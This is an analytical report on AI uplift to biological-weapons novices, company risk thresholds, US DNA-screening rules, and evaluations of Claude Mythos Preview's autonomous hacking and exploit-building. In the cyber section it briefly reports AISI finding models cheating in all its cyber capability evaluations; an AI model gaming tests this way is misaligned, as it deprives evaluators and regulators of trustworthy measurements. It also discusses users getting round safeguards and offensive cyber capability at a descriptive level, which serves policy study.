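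Novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the models 49%. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants tried to check the models' answers, and they suggest that novices relied on the models too little. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

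The study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. The ten people who did the written tasks alternated between conditions in a fixed order rather than being assigned at random, and a few participants found some of the exact questions online. The researchers also conclude too much from their finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They take this to mean that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but many people may not have mentioned a refusal, and test questions may not trigger the same refusals as an open request for help with a weapon.

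### Why the two results differ

On the same scale, the odds ratio was 4.16 for the computer tasks and about 0.78 for the core laboratory tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites the two studies as evidence that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is probably right for mid-2025 models, but the studies differed in several ways.

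The obvious explanation is hands-on skill. Keeping cells healthy takes clean technique and a trained eye, which biologists call tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube, where videos can show movements that text can only describe, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the results. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which specialists had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. The AI group did relatively worst at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces of DNA and materials on a screen. The models often chose wrongly. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI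 tools could enable bioterrorism*.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models would change little if poor manual skill had caused most of the failures, but if bad advice caused many of them, a more accurate model could raise the success rate.

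The scoring also mattered. Benchmarks give credit for each correct answer, whereas the laboratory endpoint required success at three tasks and gave no credit for completing only one or two. When hardly anyone finishes, a tool that makes each step somewhat easier can leave the final count almost unchanged.

The results of one computer task were closer to those from the laboratory. On a virology design problem, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it, 53% to 58%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this problem, so much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding information that the internet group missed. This is only weak evidence, because part of the instructions was omitted and the models refused some requests.

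Difficulty getting good answers from the models held back both groups of novices. On the benchmarks, people did better when they deferred to the models, whereas in the laboratory, deferring to a wrong answer could waste days, and a beginner had little means of recognising one. Two-fifths of the laboratory AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. More practice might not have helped much, since heavier users of the models were not detectably better at cell culture.

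Both studies used mostly the same mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so model generation doesn't explain the gap. The age of these models also affects how far either result applies to the models of 2026.

### Newer models and the missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been too high, and they may have overcorrected. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method, while a mid-2025 model got both wrong.

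For now, the evidence on newer models comes mostly from benchmarks. Hindustan Times reports that by May 2026 the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about level with teams of the best human virologists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that created this test and worked on the Zhang study, also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the index as one score that combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks. The benchmarks cover skills such as solving laboratory problems and writing code for laboratory machines.

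The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse risky questions, and refusals count against the score. An official therefore cannot tell from a lower score alone whether a model has less knowledge of biology or better safeguards. The index also involves no human participants, so it can show that models are getting better at biology problems but not how much that improvement helps a beginner in the laboratory.

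Benchmarks used to be more useful for ruling out danger. While models did worse than experts, a developer could argue that they had little to offer an attacker. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so this argument no longer works, as Luca Righetti, another senior author of the laboratory trial, points out in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. However, a high score doesn't prove that novices can do the work.

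Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, think many people take too much comfort from that gap. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Many beginners learned cell culture from the internet alone, which supports this argument. The low completion rate is evidence against it, at least for people with 39 half-day sessions and no teacher. A determined attacker might have much longer, but might also have to work in secret with poorer equipment.

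### What counts as "significant uplift"

If a law or company policy required stronger safeguards once a model gave novices "significant uplift" in making biological weapons, mid-2025 models would fall short of that threshold in the laboratory study but easily pass it in the computer study. The threshold needs to name the task, or each side can choose the study that suits it. Laboratory work is closer to making a weapon, but a trial that only measures whether people finish the whole job may detect help very late. Computer tasks give an earlier warning but would probably cause more false alarms.

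"Significant" is also ambiguous. Statisticians call an effect significant when chance is an unlikely explanation for it, while officials usually mean that it is large enough to matter. The laboratory trial found no statistically significant effect, but AI may still have helped enough to matter. A very large trial could also find a statistically significant benefit that is too small to matter.

Stating the threshold as a number would remove much of this confusion. Righetti mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as a result that would change the overall assessment. The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of that, and of the fivefold gain that Parry and colleagues asked about. It does not clearly show whether the models would meet a threshold of doubling the success rate.

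The laboratory result doesn't show that models give significant uplift, but it doesn't rule uplift out either, so the outcome depends on whether officials must prove the danger or developers must prove its absence. Zhang and colleagues want developers and governments either to demonstrate that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen the safeguards before wide release. Several companies had already added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule the danger out. Righetti likewise wants safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to build. Filters also block legitimate scientists, however, and the danger may turn out to be small.

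Timing is also a problem for any threshold that relies on trials. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory work alone. Companies usually release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, so an official deciding about a new model will have trial results only for older ones.

In the METR post, Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between, using each trial to check what the benchmark scores mean for real users. The study cost $1.9 million, which is modest by the industry's standards, and he sees a shortage of skilled staff as the bigger obstacle. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but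 not on copies that people have already downloaded.

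## Companies declare biology thresholds reached, 2025–2026

AI companies had to decide how to release their models without waiting for laboratory trials. In May 2025, the month before the novice trial began, Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a biology threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for help with known biological weapons. No government is known to have restricted any of these models because of their biological capabilities.

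### What the thresholds said

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists the thresholds the Forum's members used in May 2025. Anthropic's thresholds applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while OpenAI's covered chemical and biological threats.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline |
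|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", with funding and up to a year | The model can "significantly assist" them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools of 2021 |
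| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | The model can "substantially uplift" their weapons development, for example through novel designs | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model and its equipment make a threat without human intervention | None stated |

The "novices" in the two lower thresholds have some technical education, like many of the participants in the laboratory trial. Both thresholds use a fixed year as the baseline, which keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed. But only OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so the same model could pass one company's threshold and fall short of the other's.

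Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use their judgement, and that a single test will rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. It also recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, since information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. The companies had therefore designed these thresholds to trigger their own measures, and governments had made no commitment to act when a model reached them.

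### Acting as a precaution

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that includes stronger protection against model theft and filters that block help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards once a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but the company could apply them earlier. It did so with Opus 4, saying it had not established whether the model had reached the threshold.

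Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 (the developer's report on its safety tests), participants with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. That is a sizeable gain, but only half the fivefold gain that Parry and colleagues later asked forecasters about. Because the participants only wrote plans, the trial could not show whether they would have succeeded in a laboratory.

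ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High in biology and switched on the safeguards for that level.

Precaution made sense for the companies, but it gave officials less information about what the models could do. "We cannot rule it out" reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model, and a company could truthfully say it about a model that later proved to help novices very little.

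### Known weapons but not novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic was using two new thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September.

This was firmer than the 2025 statements, because Anthropic now said that the model had the lower capability. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, CB-2, but wrote in the system card that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it added protective measures for novel weapons as well.

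### The Action Plan and government testing

The timing of the US government's main biosecurity measures doesn't closely match that of the companies' announcements. On 5 May 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to revise or replace the DNA-screening rules. His AI Action Plan came out in July, the same month as ChatGPT agent, but the plan's screening provision mirrors the earlier order. The companies' findings may have strengthened the case for these measures, but they can't have prompted the work on screening.

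The plan also asked the White House science office to arrange for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. One reason, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the plan, is split ordering, in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies and joins them afterwards. No single supplier would see the whole sequence.

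The plan assigned CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to work with developers and the security agencies to evaluate models for national-security risks, including biological ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra briefly describes building up the federal government's capacity for such evaluations at NIST. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and the plan gave it no power to delay a release.

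The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted CAISI to focus on pandemic-level risks, because dozens of costly tests for lesser dangers would be hard to sustain. It also wanted CAISI to test a few specialised biology models. Chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, whereas some specialised models could help design a more dangerous one. The largest such model at the time, Evo 2, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, over twenty times the reporting threshold for biology models in Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order a month before Evo 2 appeared.

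In July 2026, the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for certain high-risk experiments. The policy carries out the same May 2025 order, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness office. AI is a small part of the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will convene a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

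### DNA screening becomes compulsory for some buyers

The overdue screening rules finally arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after their deadline. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how they work. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

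- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with screening software that NIST has verified
- verify who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. These penalties and NIST's checks are a real change from the 2024 framework, which relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

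The screening rules' largest gap is that they bind only people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that firms that screen have had to compete against firms that skip it.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, describes other gaps that biosecurity experts found in the rules. Kevin Esvelt, senior author of the 2023 classroom exercise, welcomed the rules but warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch.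 NIST has also received a lot of work without assured funding.

Even so, screening can hinder an attacker who uses a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed, while rules about Claude or ChatGPT cannot.

### The company chiefs' letter and the bills in Congress

In early June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require all suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and customers. The letter also asks that suppliers keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers, published the full text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

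The letter says that AI models now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It claims only "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, and adds that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, could therefore sign it alongside the company chiefs.

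The headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) turned this into a warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". A legislator who read only the headline would have thought the executives were much more certain than they were.

The letter's demands fall on DNA manufacturers and would not restrict any AI model, which is convenient for the AI companies. However, several DNA manufacturers also signed, including Twist Bioscience, and many of the largest already screen their orders. A legal duty to screen would cost them little and would also bind their less careful competitors.

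Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* adds that it would exempt materials that are clearly harmless. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

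Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. The letter had asked Congress to act "this session", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative now hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The group wants the law to cover every supplier and wants NIST to test the screening software against AI-designed sequences. California has its own bill, AB 1864, but the opinion article *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* in The Scientist warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

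Screening has support from both parties and from the industry it would regulate, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. If gridlock stalls a screening law, a law that restricts AI models on biological grounds would probably have even less chance of passing.

### Why the response was mild

Biological harm requires materials and physical work, so governments can control something besides the model. This helps explain why the US government chose DNA screening. It doesn't explain why the rules came 15 months late, since controlling materials should be urgent if they are the main obstacle for an attacker.

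Another explanation for the lack of biology restrictions is that no model had clearly reached a threshold. This fits 2025, when both companies said they were acting as a precaution. It fits 2026 less well, because Anthropic said plainly that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 and no biology restriction followed. Executive Order 14409, signed a week before that announcement, sets a threshold only for cyber capability.

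The change of administration seems to explain the federal response better than the quality of the evidence does, though officials may also have doubted the evidence. Biden's officials acted in 2023, when the evidence was much weaker, and federal demands on AI developers over biology have shrunk since then. The laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, but its results appeared in February 2026, too late to explain the response to Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

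The companies' own safeguards probably did much to spare officials an immediate decision, because each company announced the danger together with what it had done about it. SecureBio reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department moved against Claude Fable 5 amid fears that users could get around its safeguards against hacking, which is some evidence that safeguards affect whether officials act. Officials might react just as sharply if the biology safeguards failed. But a hacking model can do damage immediately, so the danger itself may also explain the different response.

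Some defences, such as vaccines, take years to prepare, so officials had no quick remedy. That lead time was also a reason to start early, but the White House biosecurity team shrank instead.

Company safeguards and the administration's priorities seem to best explain why the government has not restricted models, and the physical side of biology seems to best explain why it chose screening. This is an inference, since nobody in government appears to have explained the choice publicly.

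### A "Bio Mythos" moment

SecureBio expects a sudden policy shock in biology like the one in cybersecurity in 2026, when Claude Mythos's hacking ability pushed cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda. Officials were unprepared for Mythos even though cybersecurity experts had warned for years that such a model was coming. SecureBio expects a repeat because its charts show biological capabilities rising along with cyber capabilities. A biology shock would be harder to handle, because the danger is likely to grow gradually and officials don't agree on what should count as dangerous. They might then improvise, as they did with Fable.

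To prevent this, SecureBio wants independent evaluators to test every model that the government buys or uses. Developers that submit to testing and fix the problems testers find would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests, so that scores from different models can be compared, and a national system that keeps advanced biological abilities away from unverified users by default. Outside testers' access now varies by company, and no rule requires developers to act on the findings.

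The forecast is weaker than the proposals. Cyber and biology scores could rise together because newer models are better at most things, so a joint rise would be weak evidence of when a novice could make a pathogen. A reader commenting on the article asked how testers would prove that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and standardising the benchmarks would not answer that. There is also a tension in the argument, because if the danger grows gradually, there may never be a "moment", and governments waiting for one could act too late.

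SecureBio produces the kind of tests it recommends, so it has an interest in the outcome. Independent testing would still be useful, because officials currently learn about these capabilities mainly from companies that choose what to test.

### Defences that need a head start

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) focuses more on how long protection takes. Software companies used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Nobody can protect a population from a pathogen in that time. Work on vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and outbreak detection has to be under way before a dangerous model exists, so a government that relies on checking models just before release will start too late.

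They also worry that a company might hesitate to report dangerous biological abilities in its next model, because officials suspended an Anthropic model in June 2026 after learning of a vulnerability. No mechanism compels companies to report such findings, and without a report the government would lose time it needed to prepare defences.

The lead-time argument is persuasive even to someone who doubts that AI will help novices much, because the same defences work against natural outbreaks. 王 reports that Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. But officials can't tell from the argument how much to spend. Leicht and Phillips-Robins concede that resilience to pathogens is costly and can never be perfect, and they infer the coming danger largely from what happened in cyber. The worry about silence is also speculative so far, since Anthropic published its finding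 on Opus 5.5 in September, after the suspension.

### Earlier warning levels

The verdict on CB-2 illustrates a different problem, which is that even an honest evaluator will tend to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold of this kind. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon to conclude that the model has reached the threshold, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to one step that the model can't do or that nobody has tested. Some steps will always remain untested, because no responsible company will try to build a novel weapon.

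Companies could keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels below and between them. Each warning level would depend on a measurable trial result, such as how quickly people finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. A company would commit in advance to specific safeguards at each level and have to justify any decision not to apply them. In the laboratory trial, a warning level based on speed could have reflected the AI group's faster success at cell culture, which the main result did not show.

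Nobody has yet worked out where to set the levels. If a company sets them low, ordinary improvements will trigger them, and filters will block more legitimate research. Trials also take months, so a company that based a level on them would often learn that a model had reached it only after releasing the model. A company that wrote the levels into its own policy could also rewrite them later.

More levels would give governments more announcements like those of 2025 and 2026, which led to no restrictions. An earlier warning would help only if a government had already decided how it would respond.

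## Claude Mythos Preview and the tests of autonomous hacking

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of major banks the same day. No biology result had prompted senior officials to act so quickly. SecureBio expects biology to have a shock like the one that began in cybersecurity that day.

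### From single puzzles to a whole network

The simplest test of hacking ability is a puzzle called "capture the flag". The model receives a system with a deliberate weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from those that need only some technical background to those that usually need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

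To test longer attacks, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also covered a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment.

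| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes fairly often. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of how it would cope with industrial equipment.

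The results changed noticeably with the newer version, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model. A government that tests a model only once, at launch, could miss an improvement of this kind.

AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attack also begins after someone has given the model access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges still had no defenders in July.

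Other findings make the scores even harder to interpret. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and describes one model building on another model's progress in the same system. This saved time and money, so a test that starts every model from scratch may understate the danger from attackers who use several models. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

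### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures progress by comparing models with people. It estimates how long each of its puzzles would take a human expert, and then works out the length of puzzle that a model solves 80% of the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown to

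H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time d at eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised d to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI didn't revise d again because it could not tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump.

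Answering that question would also have required harder puzzles. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure the limit of its ability. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates of how long the rest would take.

The result also depends on how much computing the model may use. To keep its comparisons fair over time, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap to 50 million lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14 and made the trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper. That would divide the doubling time by 1.6, turning 4.7 months into about 2.9. This is only an illustration,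 since the 4.7-month and 60% figures cover different sets of models. AISI appears to have published no newer doubling time by late October 2026.

Separate measurements support the trend before Mythos. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks in general doubled every 4.2 months. AISI's own February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A doubling time of four to six months up to early 2026 therefore looks fairly solid, while the case for anything faster depends on two models and the choice of cap. Even so, an official who planned around the eight-month figure in November had an outdated number by February.

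### What Anthropic claimed and what others could check

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in real software, previously unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, in a widely used video program, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

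Anthropic's most informative comparison concerns exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to build exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had since repaired. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called this ability a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

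Carlini and colleagues also claim something close to novice uplift. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. The demonstration had no control group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners. But they slept while the model worked, so it is hard to attribute the result to their own skill. Cost would not have stopped many attackers either. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

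Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Partly to address this, they published hashes of the documents they were withholding. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and almost any change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

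Anthropic also hired security contractors to review the model's reports. In the 198 cases reviewed, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws. However, Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws it already considered most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample and agreement may be lower for the rest. A flaw can also sound more serious than it is. Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old video flaw, for example, would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

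AISI's test, the main independent check, confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack on a simulated network. That is a different ability from finding flaws in real software, so the test couldn't confirm the thousands of flaws the model was reported to have found.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

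The programme works only if defenders repair their software before attackers get a similar model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 matched the April version's three finishes in ten, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. The lead over freely downloadable models matters more, because nobody can withdraw those or monitor how people use them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lead at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At that distance, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

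Anthropic, a private company, chose who got early access. The group included many large technology firms, while small hospitals and water utilities had to wait for their suppliers to release fixes and then install them. Giving access to everyone with systems to defend would also have given attackers more chances to obtain the model. Anthropic eventually widened access in stages. In October 2026 it opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

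### Was Mythos really a jump?

Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Small models could also spot some of the same flaws, so Mythos Preview might only have continued a trend that was already visible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions for building exploits and for finding flaws.

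Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 sets of test problems on exploits into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Many of the older tests were also nearly too easy for both models, so they could not separate them. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap.

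The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that the knowledge needed to recognise these flaws was not unique to Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that the small models would have found them unaided, because picking a flaw out of a large program is harder than recognising one that somebody has already found.

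The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, offered a more direct test. Other AI tools had reportedly scanned curl already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. This is good evidence that earlier AI tools were already strong, though curl had been searched so thoroughly that it may have had few flaws left for any model to find.

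After the launch, the number of serious published flaws across 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Either a better model or $100 million of free computing spent on searching would produce such a rise, so Epoch AI leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

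Several Glasswing members were impressed. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said that it had found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's more measured account is easier to trust, since Palo Alto Networks sells protection against attacks and so had some commercial interest in the danger sounding large.

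The objection that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend fails for building exploits, where both AISI and Epoch AI found a departure from the earlier trend. It may hold for finding flaws, but even then it isn't very reassuring. An ability that doubles every few months will soon reach a dangerous level without any jump, and officials would then have less excuse for surprise. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence of safety, because a few quiet weeks after one launch are a poor guide to what attackers will do once such models are common.

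### Finance officials react first

Officials and investors had some warning. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports that *Fortune* revealed the model's existence in March, and that shares in cybersecurity companies fell. Anthropic says that before it announced the model's abilities, it had been discussing them with US government officials.

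Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met with the bank chiefs on 7 April. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, also spoke publicly about the model. The Bank of Canada, the Bank of England and officials at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington discussed the danger that month. By about 12 April, governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*.

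The timing is stronger evidence of a link than anything in the biology cases. The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement and brought together people whose systems a hacking model could threaten. AISI had not yet published its results, so officials were probably relying on what Anthropic had told them, almost none of which the public could then verify.

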